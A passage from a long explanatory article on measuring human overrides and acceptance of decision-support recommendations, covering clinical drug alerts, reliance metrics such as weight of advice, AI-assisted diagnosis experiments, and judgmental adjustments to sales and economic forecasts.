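|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interactions | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Doses | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

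Doctors seem to have better grounds for overriding allergy alerts than alerts about kidney function or older patients, but the ranking of alert types can reverse between hospitals. In a US study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, reviewers approved of 92% of allergy alert overrides and 12% of interaction alert overrides. In the Saudi sample, the figures were 62% and 84%. A hospital that switched off its allergy alerts based on the US figures could remove warnings that its own doctors were wrong to override.

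These percentages also depend on how researchers choose cases and whether they require follow-through. Like the study by Slight and colleagues, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) took most of its sample from frequent overriders, and its reviewers knew they might be assessing such clinicians. Slight and colleagues classed 68% of overrides as appropriate because the drug combination was acceptable. That share would fall to 43% (214 of 496) if clinicians also had to have done what they promised in the override reason.

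Finally, appropriateness is a reviewer's opinion of a decision and does not show what happened to the patient. Only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues examined clinical outcomes. An override judged appropriate is therefore weaker evidence that the system was wrong than an override followed by a known good outcome. The reviewer's judgment and the outcome can also differ, because patients often come to no harm from a risky combination.

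### How overrides can expose a broken alert

Doctors sometimes use override comments to protest faulty alerts. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher reading through old overrides noticed that many of the comments sounded angry. In response to an alert recommending heart drugs called beta blockers for patients who were not taking any, one comment read "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug database listed it in a different class, so the alert's rule did not recognise it. Doctors had been reporting the fault in their comments, but the comments did not go to anyone responsible for fixing it.

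In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then searched systematically for such faults. Of the 282 rules that produced alerts during the study, 120 had drawn at least ten comments. The researchers sampled the comments on each of these rules and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. They found that 62 of the 120 rules were broken, meaning that at least one alert had contradicted the rule's stated purpose, and that another 13 ignored important information in the patient's chart.

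One of the broken rules warned that a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent test. It also fired when the laboratory entered a word instead of a number, for instance because the blood sample was damaged. After the hospital group corrected the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

Counting comments was a poor way to find these faults. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often an alert drew a comment, only 8 of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 expected from a random ranking. When they ranked the rules by the share of comments with annoyed words and punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had a fault. The organisation now emails every comment from the previous day to the team that maintains the alerts.

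Override counts are more useful when they change suddenly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a review at the Mayo Clinic, where 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. One of the 11 warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match an infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April, mostly at one site, but technical staff found no error in its logic. Mayo had stopped requiring masks for everyone around then, and the alert, which was meant for infection-control staff, was interrupting bedside nurses, who considered it outside their job. The reviewers recommended sending it silently to infection control instead.

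Looking for sudden changes would not have exposed Mayo's most overridden alert, because its rate was steady. The alert prompted physicians to verify a new patient's home medications, and they took no action on 99% of about 303,000 alerts. Pharmacists and physicians share this task, and the reminder was reasonable but badly timed, because it appeared whenever a physician opened the task before the pharmacist had finished.

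Override patterns cannot reveal an alert that fails to appear. If a software upgrade disables a warning, the doctor has nothing to override, and the log contains no alert and no complaint. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that malfunctions were widespread and often long-lasting, and that missing alerts were particularly hard to detect.

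### What a high override rate can mean

Doctors may override an alert for reasons other than fatigue or carelessness. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists several, including an imprecise rule, a duplicate message, a known exception and a justified clinical decision. In Seoul, where reviewers found few alerts relevant, the high override rate mainly reflected bad advice. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital said that, in their experience, the hospital's sepsis warning had never led to the discovery of a new case.

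The Saudi hospitals had too many alerts. Their software produced more than three for every drug that physicians ordered for inpatients, and most alerts in the hospitals were about duplicate drugs. A physician who combined tablets of different strengths to make up one dose of warfarin could set off several of these. In some places, poor judgement by users also contributes to overrides. The practices that Slight and colleagues studied had already removed many false alarms, but clinicians there still overrode warnings about drug combinations that could cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

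Researchers often call the result "alert fatigue", meaning that people stop paying attention to any alerts because so many are irrelevant. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), examined 22 earlier reviews and found that only one defined fatigue measurably and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They argue that fatigue is the more likely explanation when override rates are similar for every type of alert. If people override some types much more than others, they may be misjudging those warnings, and making warnings clearer could help more than reducing their number. They propose measuring fatigue directly as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, but researchers have yet to test this measure.

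The first test cannot separate fatigue from justified overrides in the 2023 allergy data. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Fatigue would produce similar rates for both groups, but the rates would also be similar if clinicians had read every alert and nearly all of them were false alarms.

Override rates also depend on which clinicians receive an alert and for which patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports on an alert shown only for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode only 37% of 2,361 alerts, but the rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. It was 60% for patients who already had such painkillers on record and 4% for everyone else. Rheumatologists may see more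 patients who have taken these drugs for years, which could explain their higher rate without any carelessness.

Evidence from outside medicine is just as mixed. Riley cites research in which child welfare workers' overrides improved accuracy and may have reduced racial disparities, but also research in which judges' overrides of pretrial scores more often favoured white defendants.

### Why people leave no record

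The simplest motive is to save time. The kidney alert appeared when a doctor opened the chart, before the visit began, and one doctor asked in the comment box for an end to an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". The strings of random letters at the Saudi hospitals suggest the same impatience. Locked medicine cabinets on hospital wards have an override function that releases a medicine before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of research on these cabinets, cites evidence that waiting in line leads nurses to use the override as a shortcut.

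Fear of liability is more complicated, since it can lead people to put their disagreement with a tool, or their distance from it, on record. One pretrial officer told Riley about recommending against bail in rape cases, regardless of the tool's output, because a new crime after release might "come back on" the agency. That officer was content to enter an override and leave the judge to reverse it. Another agency, also afraid of blame, stated on every report that a computer had generated the recommendation and that it did not reflect the staff's opinion.

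In hospitals, liability may distort the reasons doctors record for overrides. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues note that one purpose of collecting these reasons is to have evidence, if a patient later alleges malpractice, that the doctor knew of the danger. This gives doctors an incentive to choose the reason that will look most responsible, such as "benefit outweighs risk". The study did not test whether doctors act on this incentive, and those who choose that reason could equally be sincere.

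There is better evidence that people avoid records because managers watch them. An officer in Virginia who freely overrode recommendations said that the state had questioned him about it and reviewed his compliance rate "from time to time". An officer can make the same objection in a written narrative without adding to the count of overrides. Riley also cites earlier research on police officers who interfered with the antennas on patrol cars so that managers could not hear their conversations. These interviews and observations show that this happens, but not how often.

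Many systems also make it more work to disagree than to agree. A Virginia officer must write a paragraph to override the risk tool but can accept its recommendation without writing anything. In the kidney trial, a doctor had to give a reason for overriding the alert but could click "remind me next visit" without one. Doctors clicked it 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they put the alert off again at a later visit. Samal and colleagues suggest that some were avoiding the question, though they also cite lack of time and disruption from the pandemic.

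Requiring a reason does not seem to discourage overrides much. Across the ten US sites in the study of interaction alerts, users overrode 93% of alerts at the two sites that always required a reason and 90% at the eight where it was optional. The sites differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the requirement. At the optional sites, users gave a reason for between 8% and 82% of overrides, and those who did may not have been typical.

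## What acceptance shows about the system and the reviewer

Even if a hospital logged every override correctly, it would still have to interpret the recommendations that people accepted. Suppose the software suggests pneumonia and the doctor diagnoses pneumonia. The log entry would be the same whether the doctor reached that diagnosis from the X-ray before looking at the suggestion, was leaning towards bronchitis but changed their mind after weighing the suggestion with the other evidence, or deferred to the software without studying the X-ray.

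A doctor's agreement with the system is evidence that the system was right if the doctor judged independently, but not if the doctor deferred. Suppose the system and the doctor each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. If they judge independently, they are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so an answer they share is right about 94% of the time. If the doctor always defers, an accepted answer is right only 80% of the time.

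A high acceptance rate doesn't show how much a reviewer defers to the system. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90 of 100 recommendations. Working alone, Ana would have chosen the recommended action in 85 cases, and she changes her mind in 5 of the other 15. Ben would have chosen it in only 50, and he changes his mind in 40 of the other 50. Their override logs could be identical, but Ana defers in a third of her disagreements with the system and Ben in four-fifths. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines reliance as this share, the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when their own was different. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a similar measure called the switch fraction. Calculating either measure requires the person's own answer.

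In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), eight veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. They recorded a provisional diagnosis, saw the AI's answers and could then revise. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's on 89% of findings, but little of that agreement came from relying on the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing its answers, and revised only about 5% of those that disagreed with it. Much of the agreement was also easy to reach, because most findings were absent. The AI flagged only 11% as present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would also have matched it 89% of the time.

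### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The initial figure is the person's estimate before the advice, and the final figure is their estimate after it. A weight of 0 means the person kept their estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give the example of someone who first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The weight is (155 − 150) / (163 − 150), or about 0.38, so the person moved about 38% of the way to the advice.

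Now suppose that the log contains only the advice, 163, and the final figure, 155. Any of these first estimates could lie behind it:

| First estimate | Weight of advice | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.65 | Moved most of the way to the advice |
| 150 | 0.38 | Moved part of the way |
| 155 | 0 | Kept the first estimate |
| 158 | −0.60 | Moved away from the advice |
| 170 | 2.14 | Moved past the advice |

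A longer log would not help, because each new line would add another unknown first estimate. All five cases also count as overrides because 155 differs from 163, even though the advice may have moved the person by 15 units in the first case.

If the final figure had been exactly 163, the weight would be 1 for every first estimate except 163, where the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined. On a fine scale, people seldom match the software's figure exactly by chance, so an exact match suggests that they adopted the advice. With only two options, chance matches are common, so a match is much weaker evidence of adoption.

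The formula can also give extreme weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who starts at 162, receives advice of 163 and ends at 165 has a weight of 3, although they moved only three units. Researchers therefore often drop cases with a small gap, and change weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Changing negative weights to 0 makes a person who moved away from the advice look like one who ignored it.

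In an experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that these adjustments mattered little but the averaging method mattered a lot. Averaging each participant's weights and then averaging across participants gave 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A pooled estimate, in which cases count for more when the advice is further from the first estimate, moved the company's AI from least influential to most, at 0.65 compared with 0.55 for each of the other two.

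An average can also hide how individuals behave. Himmelstein and Budescu model people as declining advice, adopting it or compromising. An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way, or that 40% of people adopted the advice outright and the rest ignored it. The formula also treats changes that people would have made on a second look alone as effects of the advice.

### Asking for a judgement first

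To calculate the weight of advice, an organisation has to collect the reviewer's first judgement before the advice appears, which requires a separate field in the decision record. But asking for that judgement can change how people respond to the advice.

In the veterinary study, another 11 radiologists saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. They marked 71% of the findings that the AI flagged as present, compared with 65% among the radiologists who judged first. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start identified 48% of findings just above that threshold and 20% just below it. For those who judged first, the figures were 40% and 25%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same on both sides of the threshold, so the larger jump among radiologists who saw its answers from the start suggests that the flag itself swayed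 them more. Fogliato and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to information received early.

Judging first made the radiologists slightly more resistant to both good and bad advice. On findings that experts usually agree about, they were right 94% of the time when the AI was right and 66% when it was wrong, compared with 96% and 62% for radiologists who saw the AI's answers immediately. Differences this small are uncertain with 19 participants, but they fit other evidence. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that laypeople and physicians both deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. A study that collects first judgements may therefore understate how much people defer in ordinary use, where the advice is usually on the screen from the start.

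Some organisations might want that extra resistance, but the evidence on whether it improves decisions is mixed. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment with 130 participants, people who answered first and then consulted generative AI did better than those who had it from the start and those who had none. They also made more use of prompts, which suggests they engaged with the AI more actively.

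An experiment on heart sounds, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, had a less encouraging result. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes how 48 physicians classified the sounds with help from an AI system while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

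One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the final stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that stage, which may have led some physicians to a wrong first judgement that the AI's wrong advice then seemed to confirm. This was a laboratory test of a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the system failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice. The result still gives reason to doubt that recording a first judgement is enough to protect people from bad advice.

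### More overrides without better ones

People can also start overriding more often without getting better at choosing what to override. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people choose which AI recommendations to accept. Each of 600 laypeople, recruited online, read 14 short biographies and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. One group saw no explanation, a second saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlights on words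 associated with gender, such as "husband".

*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university summary by Gallaga, reports that participants who saw the gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than those who saw the job-related words. But they were not significantly more accurate. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 57.1% (8 of 14), so the participants' overrides added little in any group.

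Participants who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought it most fair. But the balance between errors corrected and correct recommendations overridden was about the same at every level of perceived fairness. Participants who saw gendered words more often rejected the recommendation "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was a teacher.

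Those overrides did have the benefit of narrowing a gender gap in errors. Without explanations, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than male professors. Among participants whose explanations showed gendered words, the gap was 9.7 points. Schoeffer and colleagues found that the gap narrowed because people made different kinds of errors, not because they got better at detecting the AI's errors.

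The experiment used laypeople and biographies chosen to exclude the easiest cases, so experts on routine work might do better. Even so, someone who compared only the groups' override rates might have concluded that the gendered system made more mistakes, even though every group saw the same recommendations. Participants saw each recommendation together with the biography and answered once, so nobody can tell how many acceptances were deference.

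### Judging a system from daily experience

A manager might reply that people who use a system every day learn when to trust it. This is most plausible when cases are frequent, feedback is fast and errors are visible. For example, a postal worker checking software that reads handwritten addresses would see the envelope and the software's reading side by side hundreds of times a day, and would soon learn if the software confused 1s and 7s. The doctors at Partners HealthCare who complained about the beta blocker alert were in a similar position, because they could see the patient's beta blocker in the chart.

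Many reviewers lack these advantages. At Inha, fewer than 2% of the admissions with an alert ended in a cardiac arrest on the ward, so a doctor who cared for 50 such patients would expect to see at most one. Even with perfect feedback, a few cases are a poor guide to a system's accuracy. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the expected number of errors in 20 cases would rise from two to four, but a reviewer would still have about a one in five chance of seeing two or fewer. Over 1,000 cases, the expected number would rise from 100 to 200, which would be hard to miss in a table of results.

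Visible errors can also get past trained people. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases after a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a test result not in the case file. Physicians with access to the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate ones. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

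An organisation can sometimes notice what its reviewers miss. In the first stage of the heart-sound experiment, the physicians overrode at most about 29% of recommendations, even if all their wrong answers (19%) were overrides and they corrected every error the system made (10%). In the last stage, the system was always wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and the physicians overrode at least 58% of recommendations. The override rate had at least doubled, yet most of the physicians did not report that the system had got worse, even when asked. An organisation that logged overrides would have seen the increase, but could not have told from the log alone whether the system or the physicians had changed.

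Neely proposes a more direct test of reviewers, planting known errors among the cases and measuring how many they catch. The test should also include recommendations known to be right, to measure how many of those the reviewers wrongly reject. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

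## Forecasts in which both numbers can be scored

In medicine and the courts, it is often impossible to know how an overridden recommendation would have turned out. This is mostly not a problem in sales forecasting, because a company that kept both the software's forecast and the planner's can check each against actual sales. It doesn't need to run an experiment or guess what the planner was thinking.

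### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the error of the system's forecast minus the error of the forecast after human adjustment. Suppose the software predicts that a company will sell 100 units of a product next month, a planner raises the figure to 130, and the company sells 110. The software missed by 10 and the planner by 20, so the value added is 10 − 20 = −10 units. The planner was right to raise the forecast but raised it too far. Any increase of less than 20 units would have brought the forecast closer to sales. In general, an adjustment helps if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the software's error.

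Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, says a company has to keep the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for each product and period. For 100 products over 52 weeks, that makes 5,200 rows. He also recommends scoring a naive forecast, such as one that assumes sales will repeat last period's figure. An analyst can reconstruct this forecast at any time from the sales history. In his example, the naive forecast has an average error of 50%, the software cuts it to 40%, and managers' changes raise it to 42%. A company that had kept only its final forecasts would see an improvement of 8 percentage points over the naive forecast and might credit the managers with it.

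An average can hide large differences between products. At the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, the software's forecasts were on average 5 points more accurate than naive ones, but considerably worse for many products. Gilliland also warns that some differences are too small to matter or are due to chance.

The two errors measure AI-alone and human-with-AI performance, but human-alone performance is still unknown. Comparisons between planners also need care. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, stores the baseline, machine, adjusted and published forecasts separately, but cautions that some reviewers may receive harder cases than others. A planner who handles erratic products may have larger errors than a colleague who handles steady products and still improve the forecasts more.

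### What planners' adjustments do to accuracy

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) used one method to analyse about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. The result was similar for bias, a persistent tendency to forecast too high or too low.

The three researchers gave more detail in an earlier summary for STAtOR (2023), the magazine of the Dutch society for statistics and operations research. The data came from 16 companies or business units, and the results varied widely. Adjustments improved accuracy for 84.4% of the 32 products in a beer dataset and for 16.5% of the 759 products in a retail distribution dataset. Only two of the 16 improved on every measure.

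Planners did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it. Downward adjustments typically reduced bias by 38% and improved accuracy by 15%. Upward adjustments typically left bias unchanged and reduced accuracy by 9%. Larger cuts tended to help more, except that cutting a forecast to zero did serious damage. Larger increases generally did more harm.

Planners moved the forecast in the wrong direction in 23% of upward adjustments and 14% of downward ones. These mistakes typically more than doubled the error. In another 9% of upward adjustments and 4% of downward ones, the direction was right but the change was excessive. About two-thirds of upward adjustments helped, but the rest added enough error to make the overall result negative. An evaluator who only counted how often planners improved a forecast would have missed the overall harm.

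Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of knowledge the software lacked, although such knowledge is the usual argument for letting them adjust its forecasts. To estimate how much useful information the software lacked, the researchers used the gap between its forecast and actual sales. If it predicted 100 and the company sold 120, for example, someone might have known about the other 20. This gap was only weakly associated with whether planners adjusted the forecast. Planners were more likely to adjust if they had adjusted the previous forecast, or if the software predicted a fall in sales. They were also more likely to lower a forecast if their last one had been much too high.

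The test is somewhat hard on planners, because part of any gap is due to chance, which even a well-informed planner could not have foreseen and corrected. But chance does not explain why planners responded to their own previous adjustments.

Predictable mistakes can also be corrected. The researchers built a regression model that predicted the error in each adjusted forecast from four figures: the previous period's sales, the software's forecast, the error of the previous adjusted forecast and the size of the previous adjustment. They then subtracted the predicted error. According to STAtOR, the corrected forecasts were 19% more accurate than the software's where planners had adjusted upwards and 29% more accurate where they had adjusted downwards. Some of the gain may have come from correcting systematic errors in the software's forecasts, since the model also used those forecasts. A company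 that had discarded the software's numbers could not have built the model, because two of the four figures depend on them.

Other studies agree more about the direction of adjustments than about their size. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, an earlier study of more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies, found that adjustments improved average accuracy at three of them. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were less likely to help than downward ones. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were good at choosing the direction of an adjustment and the size of a cut, but poor at choosing the size of an increase. The paper's proposed method, which uses planners only for what they do well, performed about as well as more traditional methods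 and, in an online experiment, reduced planning time by 38%.

Planners may raise forecasts too far because they want to avoid running out of stock, which can cost more than having some left over. A planner who expects to sell 110 units might enter 130 to be safe. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, distinguish a demand forecast, which should be the best prediction of sales, from a demand plan, which also allows for the company's target for avoiding shortages. They gave forecasting tasks to 313 people, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. When the target was high, participants tended to set their forecasts too high during sales promotions. Earlier research by the same group found that forecasters allow for such targets even when told to ignore them and rewarded for accuracy.

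If the planner meant 130 as the amount to stock, scoring it as a sales forecast, with a value added of −10 units, judges it against a goal the planner did not have. Separate fields for expected sales and the amount to stock would let the company judge each number by its own purpose.

### Whether adjustments raise profit

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, measured how merchants' adjustments to sales forecasts affected profit. Their field experiment covered 17,476 products managed by 24 merchants at a chain of car parts shops. An algorithm used the forecasts to decide how much stock to hold. For one group of products it used the software's forecasts unchanged, while for the other group merchants could change the forecasts first. The two groups began with similar profit margins, stock levels and suppliers.

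Allowing merchants to change the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average. The fifth of products that had earned the most in the previous year accounted for 97% of the gain. For products between the 20th and 40th percentiles of earnings, merchants' changes reduced profit. Merchants had changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, among both high and low earners, but made somewhat larger changes to the forecasts for high earners.

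Kesavan and colleagues also worked out how the merchants had improved accuracy. Let e be the software's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and m the merchant's change. The error after the change is e + m, and its variance is

var(e + m) = var(e) + var(m) + 2 cov(e, m)

The second term is never negative, so any change that varies from product to product adds some noise. The third term is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. The variance falls only if cov(e, m) is less than −½ var(m). The corresponding rule for a single forecast is that an adjustment must be less than twice the error it corrects.

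In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 by offsetting the software's errors, for a net reduction of about 1,768. Raising or lowering all the forecasts by a fixed amount could not have reduced the variance, so the merchants apparently knew something about individual products that the software did not. This is stronger evidence of useful private knowledge than Fildes and colleagues found, but it comes from one company.

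Better forecasts did not always bring more profit. Merchants' changes raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, although their effect on accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Forecast value added could therefore be a poor guide for a company that wants to increase profit.

An earlier experiment at a car parts retailer had the opposite overall result. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), managers' overrides significantly reduced profit, although managers outperformed the software on products whose sales were still growing. Merchants in the later experiment also helped most with growing products. People may have an advantage with these because a new product has little sales history for software to learn from. The two experiments also gave people different powers.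 In the later one, merchants changed a forecast and the algorithm still set the stock, which may have limited the damage from a bad change. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues also treat the degree of human control as important in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (2023), a field experiment in retail that distinguished full automation, automation that people can adjust, and augmentation.

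### Changing a pooled forecast

A recommendation can also combine the forecasts of several people or AI systems. Averaging them usually improves accuracy because some of the errors cancel out. Someone may then change the average before publishing it, perhaps because they think the group has missed recent news.

Suppose a pool gives an event a 70% chance and an editor publishes 85%. Forecasters often score such predictions with the Brier score, where lower is better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines it for yes-or-no questions as (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

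| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, 70% | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| Published forecast, 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| Value added by the editor | +0.0675 | −0.2325 |

If the organisation stores only the 85%, it can calculate the second row but not the first or third. If the event happens, the published forecast scores 0.0225, which looks good. But the editor improved the forecast if the pool was at 70%, and made it worse if the pool was at 95%, which would have scored 0.0025.

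A single event can't show whether the editor improved the forecast, even when both numbers are available. If the pool was exactly right and the editor had no good reason to change it, the event would still happen 70% of the time, and the editor would get the better score each time it did. But the editor would lose more when the event didn't happen than they gained when it did, so a baseless adjustment would score worse on average over many such events. The editor scores better in the long run only if such events happen more than 77.5% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

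Finding that out takes a lot of events. If the editor's 85% was exactly right, the gain per event would average 0.0225, with a standard deviation of about 0.107. The average gain would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after about 90 independent events. If the pool's 70% was right instead, showing that the editor was doing harm would take about 150 events.

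Luck can also decide whole forecasting tournaments. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes a World Cup prediction contest that its author won in 2010 with back-of-the-envelope estimates. The author did much worse in later contests, once competitors started using data from the football federations.

The pool and the published figure can be compared directly when both are scored on the same question, because the difficulty is the same. An organisation comparing two editors who handled different questions would need to correct for differences in difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes one method, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For questions traded on a prediction market, the estimate is the Brier score of the market's forecast.

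To recover the pooled forecast, an evaluator needs to know how the organisation combined the individual forecasts as well as what they were. Suppose five forecasters give 40%, 75%, 75%, 80% and 80%. The mean is 70% and the median is 75%. An editor can also change the result by leaving someone out. Without the forecaster who gave 40%, the mean is 77.5%, and a record containing only the other four forecasts would not show that anyone had been left out.

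*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) tested this kind of selection using forecasting tournaments. For each question, it compared the pool of all thirty forecasts with pools of only the ten or twenty ranked highest by various indicators. Selecting forecasters by their past accuracy improved the pool. Selecting forecasts by the quality of their written explanations did little, because the quality scores were better for identifying poor forecasts than excellent ones, and a median already gives poor forecasts little influence. The study could measure these effects because it had kept the forecasts that each rule excluded.

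AI systems now make some of these adjustments themselves. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) produces several forecasts for each question, and a "supervisor" agent then examines where they disagree and revises the result. The revised forecasts had substantially better Brier scores than a simple average. This doesn't show that a human editor would do as well, but a human's revisions could be compared with the average in the same way. In sales forecasting, *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model instead of a planner to adjust the baseline forecast. The model can make only certain kinds of change and must support each with evidence. The paper cites earlier findings that people's manual adjustments can introduce bias and go undocumented.

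### Rerunning economic models without the adjustments

Economists who forecast growth and inflation usually start with a mathematical model and adjust its output. Most publish only the final figure. In June 2008, the average forecast in a survey of banks and research institutes was that the US economy would grow by 1.5% that year and 1.7% the next. The economy shrank by 0.3% in 2008 and by 2.8% in 2009. Franses (2021) points out in *Modeling Judgment in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that nobody can tell from the survey whether the models, the adjustments or both were wrong.

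Sometimes researchers can recover the missing forecast. The CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting agency, had not stored its model's past forecasts. In *One model and various experts*, Franses, Kranendonk and Lanser (2011) recreated them by rerunning earlier versions of the model for 1997 to 2008. They found that the agency's experts had adjusted every forecast, more often upwards than downwards. The experts' forecasts were far more accurate than the model's, especially for the near future.

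Such a rerun requires the old version of the model and the data as they stood at the time. Statistical offices revise their figures for years, and a model run on revised data would use information the forecasters lacked, making the model look better than it was and the forecasters' adjustments look worse.

Forecasters can avoid this work by keeping both versions. In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, obtained adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from four prominent forecasters of the US economy. The adjusted version was more accurate in 62% of 841 forecasts for the next quarter. The share ranged from 55% to 68% among the forecasters and varied much more by subject. Adjustments improved 90% of the short-term interest rate forecasts but only 36% of the import forecasts.

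Information that the models lacked probably explains some of this range. The models used quarterly data, while forecasters could look up current interest rates on any day. Forecasters had few reliable figures on imports at the time, so they had little to add to the model's import forecasts. McNees notes that timing does not explain everything, since adjustments also improved forecasts of corporate profits, for which data arrive late.

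He also explains why comparing forecasters with each other would not have worked. Some forecasters published unadjusted forecasts, and these were usually less accurate than other forecasters' adjusted ones. But the two groups used different models, so either the adjustments or the models could have caused the difference in accuracy.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as an unadjusted forecast. If a model's predictions have been too low for several quarters, a simple rule can raise the next one automatically. McNees counted such fixed rules as part of the model. In *Is forecasting with large models informative?*, Mestre and McAdam (2011) tested rules of this kind on a large model of the euro area and found that they had a significant effect on accuracy. If an evaluator removes the rule along with the forecaster's judgement, the forecaster may get credit for an improvement that the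 rule could have made.

Franses proposes turning judgement into a rule that others can check. A forecaster starts with a simple model and adjusts it only when an additional indicator passes a preset threshold. The forecaster reports the threshold with each forecast, so anyone can later separate the adjustment from the model and see which one caused an error. Franses demonstrated the method on economic growth in 52 African countries. A strict rule leaves less room for one-off knowledge, such as news of an unexpected law, even though such knowledge is one of the better reasons for a person to intervene.

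### When the actual figure is misleading

All these comparisons assume that the final figure would have been the same whichever forecast people used. This assumption can fail for sales figures because a company cannot sell more than it has in stock. Suppose the software predicts sales of 100 units, the planner cuts the forecast to 80 and the company stocks 80. If customers want 100, it sells 80 and runs out. Judged by recorded sales, the planner was exactly right and the software was 20 units too high, for a value added of +20. Judged by what customers wanted, the software was exactly right and the value added was −20.

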